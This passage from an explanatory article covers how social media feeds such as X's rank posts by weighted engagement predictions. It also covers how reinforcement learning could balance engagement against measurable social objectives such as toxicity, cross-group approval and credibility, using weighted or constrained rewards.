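# Training social media ranking by reinforcement learning to balance engagement and social responsibility

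## How does a feed rank posts, and what does reinforcement learning change?

A social media feed is the list of posts that a service such as X, Facebook or TikTok shows a user who opens it. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so software picks a few dozen and puts them in order. The ranking policy is the rule it uses to do this for a given user at a given moment. Large platforms base the policy mainly on engagement signals, which are recorded user actions that they treat as signs of interest, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or the time spent watching a video.

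Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In a feed, the actions are orderings of posts. Designers choose what the reward measures, so they can include a social objective, meaning a public-interest goal beyond engagement, such as less exposure to harmful posts or less hostility between political groups. Evidence on whether this works is scattered. Some companies have described training rankers by reinforcement learning on live users, other researchers have worked with simulated users, and several field experiments changed real people's feeds for a social goal without using reinforcement learning.

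### From candidate posts to a finished feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example because it has released much of the code behind its default "For You" feed. It first released code in March 2023, then published the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026 and extended it in May and August.

Each time a user opens the feed, the system first collects candidate posts. The documentation that X (2026) released in May describes two main sources. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and Phoenix returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The pool of candidates is small compared with the whole platform. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does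 Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put it at roughly 1,500 posts for the 2023 system, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put it at about 1,700 for a version from 2025.

A first round of filters then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions. Eleven suggest interest: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, lingering on the post, and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post.

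A weighted sum turns these probabilities into one number:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of action i. The four unfavourable actions have negative weights, so a post that the user seems likely to report ranks lower. Li and Gao distinguish between estimating the probabilities and choosing the weights. Estimating the probabilities is a forecasting task with right and wrong answers, whereas the platform has to judge how much a reply should count relative to a like.

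For much of 2026, outsiders could not see that judgement. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) pointed out that the January release showed that weights existed but gave no values, and Dataconomy reported that X had removed them for "security reasons". The May release also lacked the values. Roberg's *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (2026) found more than sixty named parameters in the code, but the file that should have defined them was missing. X published the values on 13 August 2026, in a release that ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) describes as 10 to 15 times the size of the earlier code.

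Social Media Today, citing Business Insider's reading of the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply or a quote, and about 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights are −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. The table applies some of these weights to an imaginary user and post, using invented probabilities.

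| Predicted action | Weight | Assumed probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | +0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | +0.020 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | +0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **+0.050** |

If the estimated chance of a report rises from 0.02% to 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the score falls to −0.020. The large negative weight matters because reports are so rare. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the August code with the help of AI, explains that the weights multiply the probability that this viewer will act, and that the formula never counts the likes or reports a post has already received. The claim that one report wipes out 468 likes, which spread after somebody divided 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong.

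The same blog post describes several adjustments after the sum. The system multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. It also reduces the score of an author's second post to 62.5% and the third to 43.75%. It then selects 50 posts, and a last set of filters removes spam, graphic violence and other restricted material. The user sees 35 posts, with advertisements between them. By the blog post's count, the August code has about sixty separate predictions, compared with 15 in the May documentation, but the structure is the same.

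X still has not released the systems that use Grok, its large language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Bekavac and Mayer had already found 13 points in the 2025 version of the older code where the running system depended on an unreleased model, list or setting. The components that filtered and ranked posts were among the hardest to inspect.

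Predicting engagement in this way is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Training fits the model's probabilities to records of past events, such as whether a user who saw a post liked it. Even a perfect model of this kind would not show whether a like is worth having or how today's feed affects next week's visits. People set the weights separately and revise them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of platforms generally. Li and Gao note that between the 2023 and 2026 releases, X cut its weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.

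### Why platforms rank by engagement

Most large social platforms earn their money from advertising, and users who stay longer see more ads. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* makes this connection in its report on two new models that Musk announced in October 2026. He said one better predicts how long a user will spend on a post, and the other retrieves posts people read to the end. Musk also published a chart of rising time spent on X. Nobody has independently verified the figures, and he gave no evidence separating the new models' effect from that of other changes.

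Experiments that remove the ranking give better evidence. In one that Guess and colleagues published in 2023, a sample of Facebook and Instagram users received a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Ranked feeds also seem to bring people back on more days, but that gain is smaller, typically a single-digit percentage, and most of the evidence comes from company experiments that outsiders cannot check.

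The business usually cares most about retention, the share of users who keep coming back. A user who leaves for good stops seeing advertisements, posting, and replying to others. But retention can only be measured days or weeks later, and it can rarely be traced to one post among the hundreds that a user saw. A like comes within seconds and is tied to a single post, so platforms use engagement as a proxy for retention, which they cannot observe when they rank posts. Likes and replies also help retention by rewarding people who write posts without pay.

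Clicks are an imperfect proxy for satisfaction because people also click on misleading headlines that leave them annoyed. Partly for this reason, YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time in 2012, accepting fewer clicks in the short run. Ranking by watch time is still supervised prediction, with a better target. Reinforcement learning instead includes users' later visits in the reward that the policy learns to increase.

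### The feed as a Markov decision process

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, whose few parts each have a natural counterpart in a feed.

The **state** is the information the system has when the user opens the app, including recent likes and replies, followed accounts, the time of day, and the available posts. The **action** is the ordered list of posts the system shows. After each action comes a **reward**, perhaps the minutes the user then spends, and the user moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The user may return tomorrow in a good mood, return with different interests, or not return at all. The feed's ranking rule is a **policy**, which assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state.

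The last part is the **discount factor**, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the present visit, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. With γ at 0 only the present visit matters. With γ at 0.99, a minute of attention a hundred visits from now still counts for about 0.37 of a minute today.

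"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. For a feed this can only be roughly true, because no platform observes whether a user has slept badly or just quarrelled with a relative, and either may affect tomorrow's visit more than anything in the log.

The set of possible actions is also enormous, since choosing and ordering ten posts from 1,500 candidates allows more than 10³¹ different feeds. X's system avoids this problem by scoring each post separately, using a transformer designed so that one candidate cannot affect another's score, and then sorting the posts by score. This sort is close to the best policy for a single visit if the reward is the weighted sum of the user's actions and posts do not influence each other much.

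A learner with this one-step horizon is called a bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. Like a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts, it has to divide its pulls between the one that has paid best so far and others it has hardly tried. A bandit differs from a supervised model because its choices determine what data it collects. A bandit that also takes the user's state into account is usually called a contextual bandit. Neither kind accounts for the effect of its choice on the next state. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a small example in X's code, an optional mode, off by default, that uses a bandit to pick a little-seen post for a trial in the feed.

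Full reinforcement learning includes the next state in the calculation. This makes training much harder, particularly when the platform has to learn from logged data, the records of what an earlier policy showed users and how they responded. The extra effort is worthwhile only if today's feed affects the user's visit tomorrow.

### Two feeds compared

Suppose a platform can choose between two feeds. With Feed A, a user spends 30 minutes a day on the platform and returns the next day with probability 0.90. With Feed B, the same user spends 25 minutes a day and returns with probability 0.95. For simplicity, assume that these numbers never change and that a user who misses a day never returns.

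A one-step learner compares 30 with 25 and picks A. A learner that plans over all future visits adds up the expected minutes. For A, the first day brings 30 minutes, the second 30 × 0.90, the third 30 × 0.90², and so on. The series has a simple total:

A: 30 / (1 − 0.90) = 30 / 0.10 = 300 minutes

B: 25 / (1 − 0.95) = 25 / 0.05 = 500 minutes

A user stays with feed A for ten days on average and with feed B for twenty. Daily visits to feed B are shorter, but the feed gains much more time from the extra days than it loses from the shorter visits.

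| Period | Feed A, expected minutes | Feed B, expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 30 | 25 |
| First 7 days | 157 | 151 |
| First 9 days | 184 | 185 |
| First 30 days | 287 | 393 |
| All future days | 300 | 500 |

B overtakes A in total minutes only on the ninth day, so a company that compared totals after a one-week test would choose the feed that is worse for its own business. A low discount factor can cause the same mistake. The totals above use γ = 1, so they are discounted only by the chance that the user leaves. For other values, A is worth 30 / (1 − 0.90γ) and B is worth 25 / (1 − 0.95γ), which are equal at γ = 5/6 (about 0.83). Below that value, even a learner that plans ahead picks A.

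A one-step learner would also choose B if the designers added a bonus of more than 100 minutes for every next-day return, because at exactly 100 minutes the two options tie (25 + 0.95 × 100 = 30 + 0.90 × 100). But the designers would have to know the right bonus. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of a return from experience and revises the estimate as users change.

Those estimates need a lot of data. Real changes to a ranking policy seldom move the return rate by five percentage points. A rise from 0.900 to 0.901 would add about 1% to feed A's lifetime minutes, which is a valuable gain for a large platform. Detecting it in a conventional experiment (5% significance, 80% power) would take about 1.4 million users in each group. This is a large part of why platforms keep relying on likes and replies even when they want retention.

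B's advantage in this example comes from engagement alone. A platform with no concern for the public would still prefer B if it considered its own long-term interest. A feed that tires or disappoints its users will tend to do worse when judged this way.

The sum counts only the user's minutes. Suppose feed B gets its higher return rate by steadily showing posts that ridicule the other political side. Any harm to the people ridiculed, or to the user's relatives and fellow voters, does not change the 500 minutes, so B still wins by the same margin. A longer horizon cannot correct this. Harm to other people affects the choice between A and B only if the designers find a way to measure it and either include it in the reward or put a limit on it.

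## How can a social objective be measured well enough to reward?

A reinforcement learning system needs a numerical reward for every feed it shows, soon enough to learn from it. Likes and replies arrive within seconds, but nobody can look up how much one person's feed added to hostility between political groups. Designers who want to reward a social objective therefore have to choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and accept its errors.

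A proxy for a social objective can describe a property of a post, such as whether the text contains an insult; an effect on one user, such as whether they feel colder towards the other party after reading the post; or an effect on a society, such as whether rival parties still accept election results. A computer can score a post before anyone sees it, but measuring the post's effect on a user takes a survey or weeks of observation. Effects on a society are harder still to isolate, because societies change over years for many reasons besides their feeds, and there is no identical society to compare with. Most proxies that a ranking system could use therefore describe posts.

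| Measure | What receives a score | Whose judgement it copies | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | The wording of a post | People who labelled the training examples | Before anyone sees the post |
| Language model with written values | How strongly a post expresses or promotes a value | The scholars who wrote the definitions | Before anyone sees the post, at a higher computing cost |
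| Approval across groups | Reactions from opposing sides | Users on both sides | After both sides react, or earlier as a prediction |
| Credibility score | The accuracy of a post or the record of its source | Fact-checkers, volunteers or a language model | At once for a known source, later for a new claim |
| Survey about one post | A user's opinion of that post | Users who answer | After viewing, or earlier as a prediction |
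| Survey about the user | Satisfaction, well-being or attitudes | Users who answer | Days to months later |

Post scores still have to become one number for a whole feed, and many users never reach the bottom of it. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, allow for this by weighting each position p by the chance that the user gets that far, which they set at λᵖ:

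feed score = Σ λᵖ × (score of the post in position p)

With λ at 0.8, a user sees about five posts on average. The first position has a weight of 0.8 and the tenth a weight of 0.11, so a harmful post counts about seven times as much at the top as in tenth place. With λ at 0.95, the user sees about twenty posts on average, and a harmful post counts only about 1.6 times as much at the top as in tenth place. The formula works with any post score, so its usefulness depends on how good that score is.

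### Toxicity classifiers

For most of the past decade, the usual score for harmful language came from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, among others. The service will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no help in moving to another tool. Its labels will remain in use through Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, which was trained on data that Jigsaw released.

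*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API and concluded that it had never been fit for its central role in research. Some of the trouble came from its definition of toxicity, which requires text to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Annotators were told they could apply the label when either condition held. It is also doubtful that rudeness drives people away, since people in one experiment spent less time on their feeds after toxic posts were removed.

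The score is also easy to misread as a probability. Jigsaw scaled it against a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a much larger share than in real feeds. If four in five comments with a score of 0.8 were toxic in the balanced set, only about 7.5% of posts with that score would be toxic on a feed where 2% of all posts are. A designer who subtracted the raw score from the reward as an estimate of harm would push down many harmless posts.

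Two technical details of the service matter more for training than they did for research. It scores only the first 501 characters, so an insult further down is not penalized. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a standard collection of texts with a later version, around 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. If a ranking policy had been in training at the time, its social reward would have jumped even though its feeds had stayed the same.

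Perspective performs worst when researchers use it to measure something other than rudeness. One test compared its scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. No cut-off for flagging tweets produced an F1 score above 0.33, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag with the share of deserving posts that get one. A platform that rewarded low toxicity scores in order to reduce political incivility would be training its ranking towards a different goal.

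### Errors that fall unevenly

Random errors make a reward noisy, but they tend to cancel out over millions of feeds. An error that always affects the same people persists, and training builds it into the ranking policy.

Jigsaw's early tests found that its model rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic because it named an identity. Its researchers published the failure, added harmless text containing such words to the training data, and later ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Later studies still found that the service flags LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs too often, while it misses hatred of minorities that contains no obvious slurs. Scores can also depend on language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. If the penalty were proportional to the score, the English speaker would lose almost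 ten times as much reach.

Dialect bias has a similar pattern. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. The labels caused part of this bias. Annotators who knew that a tweet was probably in that dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so better instructions can remove some of the bias before training. Perspective also over-flags African-American English, but nobody outside Jigsaw can tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused it, because Jigsaw never fully documented them.

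Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to report its accuracy separately for each language and to take the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input. This context would help distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, but using it would mean collecting more personal data about the minorities the change is meant to protect, a drawback they acknowledge. They would also replace the model's confidence score with a measure of how much human raters agree, which would show which posts are contested. A ranker could then apply the full penalty only where most raters see harm.

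### Scores for constructive posts

To learn what to show, a ranker needs rewards for good posts as well as penalties for bad ones. In April 2024, Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes" to Perspective. *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (Hi-Network, 2024) describes them as scores for traits such as nuance, curiosity, reasoning and personal storytelling. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, has published human-annotated comments that others can use to test such scores.

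Jigsaw's researchers tried ranking news comments by three of these traits: constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) describes an experiment in which 460 American news readers saw ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide. Some readers saw the comments in the newspaper's own order, and others saw those that scored highest for one of the traits. Under the political piece, ranking by curiosity raised the average rating for informativeness from 2.13 to 2.65, about half a standard deviation, and ranking by constructiveness did about as well. Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference there, and some readers found the stories emotional or biased.

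Readers found personal stories and constructive comments under the restaurant guide more informative than the newspaper's selection, but they found curious comments no more informative. People deciding where to eat have little use for other people's questions. A fixed reward for curiosity would therefore help in some conversations and do nothing in others. Constructive comments also tended to be long, which many readers disliked. The study measured people's opinions of a mock comment section and did not use reinforcement learning or a live platform.

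### Approval from opposing groups

Bridging can also mean that people on opposing sides approve of a post, whatever its wording. Suppose that 60% of left-leaning users and 5% of right-leaning users would approve of post A, while 30% of each group would approve of post B. Ranking by the average of the two shares puts A first, at 32.5% against 30%. Ranking by their product puts B first, at 0.09 against 0.03, because the product stays low when either group's approval is low.

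X's Community Notes, in which volunteers attach corrections to posts, favours notes that win approval from people on both sides of the division that most splits opinion on the post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in tests by the company's researchers, notes chosen this way were rated more helpful and corrected more false beliefs. The paper also cites a 2020 internal Facebook study, which found that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience were more respectful and helpful than comments that only one side reacted to.

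Measuring approval across opposing groups does not require anyone to define harm, but two groups can agree on something false or share contempt for a third. A personalised feed may also seldom show a post to the other group, which leaves little evidence about how its members would react. The platform then has to predict that group's approval from similar posts, and those predictions will be weakest for posts that only one group has seen.

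### Language models as raters

A classifier such as Perspective needs thousands of labelled examples for each trait. A large language model can work from a written definition, so it can score posts for almost any idea that social scientists have described carefully.

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) adapts political science surveys to score posts. The surveys measure eight attitudes in people, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working across party lines. In the adapted version, raters judge how far a post would promote each attitude in readers. For dislike of the other party, a rater checks for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets 1 point if it has neither, 2 if it has one and 3 if it has both. The eight ratings are added to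 give a total between 8 and 24.

Two members of the team rated 405 political Facebook posts in this way. Their agreement was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 received the same instructions, and its total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals. That is close enough to sort a feed roughly as the two researchers would, though many posts would appear in different positions. Because the two raters had also developed the coding scheme, their agreement shows that trained people can apply it consistently, but not that ordinary Democrats and Republicans would give the same ratings.

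The score still only predicts readers' reactions from the text alone. Experiments with re-ranked feeds found lower partisan animosity, but a ranker trained on the score would receive its reward whether or not a particular reader's feelings changed.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach from one political goal to 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tolerance, tradition, achievement and the protection of nature. GPT-4o reads a post with its images and links and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. Each user has a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings. A rating of 6 for caring adds 6 points for a user who gives that value a weight of 1, and subtracts 6 for a user who gives it −1.

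To check the ratings, the researchers used 4,562 posts from X that at least four people had already rated. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human average by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater measured against the others. The model did slightly worse than people on the values of stimulation, hedonism and achievement. Beating a single rater is a modest standard when raters disagree this much, and the result reflects the vagueness of the values as much as the model's skill.

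A second test measured whether users could see the difference. The researchers showed 141 X users two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They always recognised a feed ranked by the protection of nature, but did no better than chance (47.1%) for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others. A score that looks sound on average can therefore be close to meaningless to users for a particular value.

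A post scores 0 on the scale whether it lacks the value or contradicts it. A recipe and a racist rant would both score 0 for tolerance, so rewarding a ranker for tolerance alone would not teach it to rank the recipe higher. Designers would need a separate penalty for posts that contradict the value. The platform can limit the cost of rating by rating each post once and reusing the result for every user, because the rating does not depend on who is reading.

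### Credibility of news

Older credibility scores often rate the source instead of the post. Facebook has used the diversity of a publisher's audience, the amount of ordinary traffic its website receives, and its position in the network of links between sites. Such scores are available as soon as an article appears, but they rate a reliable newspaper's worst article as highly as its best.

Bayiz and colleagues score individual posts by credibility, which they define as the probability that a random human rater would judge the post not to be misinformation. They estimate this from Community Notes, where users write notes saying whether a post is misleading and other users rate those notes helpful or unhelpful. Each "helpful" rating counts as a vote for the note's verdict, and each "unhelpful" rating counts as a vote against it. Because most posts have few notes, GPT-4o also judges the post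 after reading related news articles, and its verdict counts as ten votes.

Suppose one note calls a post misleading and receives 30 helpful and 10 unhelpful ratings. Based on the human ratings alone, the post's credibility is 10/40, or 0.25. If GPT-4o classifies the post as sound, credibility rises to (10 + 10)/(40 + 10), or 0.40. With ten times as many human ratings, the same classification would raise it only to 0.27. With no notes, the model's output alone sets credibility to either 0 or 1. The formula also counts every "unhelpful" rating as support for the post, although a reader may agree that the post is false and still find the note badly written.

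The language model's best version reached an F1 of 79% on 1,165 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had judged. Its news archive went back only to January 2024. The news improved its verdicts considerably on claims from 2024, but on older claims, recent articles with little connection to the subject seemed to make them worse. A breaking story would pose the same problem, because it spreads before there is much reporting to check it against.

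The re-ranking step works without the platform's own scores. It tries to put credible posts where users will see them while moving each post as few places as possible, and a weight sets the balance between these two goals. For comparison, the researchers used the original scores to compute the Pareto optimal trade-offs, where no other order could improve credibility without lowering the original score. The re-ranking step came within 4% of these trade-offs for users who read about five posts, and within 7% overall. By this measure, a browser extension could do nearly as well as the platform itself. The test feeds were simulated from real posts ordered by number of likes, so the results don't show whether re-ranking would change what people read or believe.

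### Asking users

None of the scores so far include the user's own opinion of the feed. Platforms can survey users, and five of the seven platforms whose staff took part in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper already did. A typical question is whether a post was worth the user's time. Only a tiny fraction of views lead to an answer, so the companies train a model to predict how users would have answered for the rest. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, explains in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that this uses the same technology as predicting a click.

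Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. They can still be useful across millions of posts. When Facebook included predicted answers to the "worth your time" question in its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. For example, users answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Few users choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered a range of superlatives up to "absolutely outstanding".

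Surveys about users' lives come closer to the social objective, but even large ranking changes typically shift well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in a conventional experiment (5% significance, 80% power) takes about 6,300 respondents in each group. That is feasible for comparing two finished rankers, but a learning system tries many variations and needs a reward for each, so it cannot wait months for such a weak signal.

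Narrower questions work better than broad ones. Workshop participants said, for example, that a platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but will struggle to raise teenagers' general well-being. Some researchers are also working with Meta to make Facebook's feed respond to volunteers' feedback over several months, according to WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*.

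### What companies have learned

Public knowledge of company practice comes largely from leaks and from people willing to share what they know. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked for platforms, brought 18 specialists together for a day and then looked for published or leaked evidence for the points the specialists agreed on. Much of what the participants reported has no public data to support it.

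They agreed that posts with high predicted engagement are often of low quality, particularly in politics and health, and that giving quality some weight often helps a platform keep its users. The best evidence is a Facebook experiment that removed many quality scores from the feeds of a random group. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it ranked tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

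In both cases, as with feeds A and B, a short test suggested the wrong conclusion. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit two years away. The largest short-term effects at Facebook came from scores for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements, which annoy the person who opens them. The experiment gives much less reason to expect a commercial benefit from reducing harm to people outside the feed.

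Easily collected negative signals can also replace surveys. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small "X" that hides a post to predict which posts a user would dislike. Ranking with those predictions raised answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3% and cut widely shared inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. But users also hide and report posts to harm opponents, so some platforms limit how much any one person's signals count.

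### Why a better post score may leave society unchanged

Suppose a ranker trained with a perfectly accurate hostility score learns to show half as many hostile posts. The reward has improved as much as the designers hoped, but whether society has become less hostile depends on several further steps.

One score per post cannot represent harm that depends on the viewer. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) combined film ratings with viewers' warnings about sensitive content. In a sample of 1,000 users, 57.3% gave higher average ratings to films without a warning for blood or gore, but a large minority did not. Films are very different from political posts, but people also react differently to the same post.

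A reward based on the average also doesn't account for which users benefit. Removing one hostile post from each of a hundred feeds earns the same reward as removing a hundred from the feed of one person who sees little else, although the effects on those people may be very different. YouTube once designed a change specifically for the 5% of users who saw the most unhealthy content, but an average-based reward would not have favoured this over an equal reduction spread across all users.

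A real change in users may not change society, because they also talk to people who saw a different feed and get news and opinions from elsewhere. Publishers and politicians also adapt to what the ranking favours. When Iyer worked at Meta, many publishers told the company that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of. If a new reward changed what they write, it would affect all users, including those who kept the old feed. An experiment comparing two groups of users would not detect this effect, because both groups would be reading from the same changed supply of posts. Small or null results in such experiments therefore cannot rule out an effect on society, and a rising post score does not establish that the effect is good.

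## How is one policy trained on two goals?

Suppose a platform has chosen a social score and can compute it for every feed. Each feed then has an engagement score and a social score, but reinforcement learning can maximize only one number. The designers can add the two scores together, or they can train on engagement while holding the social score to a limit. These two methods can produce very different feeds from the same data.

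### The weighted sum

The simplest combined reward is

reward = E + wS

where E is the engagement a feed earns, S is its social score, and w is the number of points of engagement the designers would give up for one more point of S. With w at 0.5, a change that adds 10 points of S is worth making if it costs 4 points of E, but not if it costs 6.

The right weight w depends on the units. If engineers stretch the social score from a 100-point scale to a 200-point scale, the same w counts twice as much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Pinterest used reinforcement learning to choose the weights for ranking advertisements. Training became faster and more stable once the team rescaled each predicted probability to run from 0 to 1 within every batch of data.

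The most common approach in practice is to train a single policy on a weighted sum of rewards, according to *MORL-A2C* (2026), which does this to recommend healthier food. Computing a separate policy for each possible trade-off usually takes too much computing power when there are many items to recommend.

A weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose the platform can choose between three policies. A favours engagement, C favours the social score, and B lies in between. The last three columns show each policy's reward at three weights.

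| Policy | E | S | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 108 | 112 | 116 |
| B | 85 | 40 | 101 | 109 | 117 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 96 | 114 | 132 |

Compared with A, B has 15 fewer points of E and 20 more of S, so it beats A only if w is above 0.75. Compared with C, B has 25 more points of E and 50 fewer of S, so it beats C only if w is below 0.5. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects B. The choice jumps from A to C when w passes 4/7, or about 0.57. A team that raised w in small steps would see no change until that point and then lose 40% of its engagement at once.

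B is still Pareto optimal, because neither of the other policies is better on both scores. A weighted sum never selects it because it lies below the straight line from A to C on a graph of E against S. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) notes that a weighted sum is sure to reach every Pareto optimal option only when those options form a curve that bulges outwards. A platform cannot assume that its options form such a curve.

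### A limit in place of a weight

Constrained training starts from a required level of the social score:

maximise E, subject to average S ≥ c

Here c is the lowest acceptable average. The general model is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes as an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more added costs, each with its own upper bound. A platform could set one bound for harassment and another for false news without deciding how large a drop in one would make up for a rise in the other.

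In the example, requiring S to be at least 35 rules out A. If one policy must serve everyone, the platform selects B because it has more engagement than C.

Nobody can list and compare every possible policy for a real feed, so training usually turns the limit into a penalty. The reward becomes

reward = E + λ(S − c)

and after each round the system updates the penalty multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − S))

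In this update, S is the average social score in the latest round and η is a small positive number that sets how fast λ changes. If S is below c, c − S is positive and λ rises, so the social score counts for more in the next round. If S is above c, λ falls and engagement counts for relatively more. The "max" stops λ from going below 0, because a negative λ would reward a low social score.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that a version of this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve. They also tried it on an advertising problem, where the limit protected the company's worst-case revenue.

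Because c is fixed, the new reward ranks policies the same way as a weighted sum with w = λ, so adjusting the multiplier cannot lead the learner to B either. Suppose c is 35, η is 0.01, λ starts at 0, and the learner picks the best of the three policies in each round. It picks A four times while λ climbs to 0.60. That is above 0.57, so the learner switches to C, whose high social score pulls λ down to 0.05, and then returns to A. It settles into a cycle of 14 rounds, 11 with A and 3 with C. Over the cycle, S averages exactly 35 and E averages about 91.

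If the platform is allowed to mix policies, the best way to meet the average limit is to serve A in about 79% of sessions and C in about 21%. This earns six points more engagement than B, but about 79% of sessions then have a social score of 20, far below 35.

The designers could get B by charging for the shortfall in each session:

reward = E − k × max(0, 35 − S)

When k is 2, A earns 70, B earns 85 and C earns 60. B earns the most for any k above 1, because scores above 35 earn nothing extra, so C's 90 now counts the same as a 35.

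A company can also put the limit on engagement instead. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes engineers searching for ranking weights that improve retention while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. A platform could use the same rule when raising a social score, but the rule would reject any improvement that reduced engagement, so in the example it would always keep A.

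### What an average limit permits

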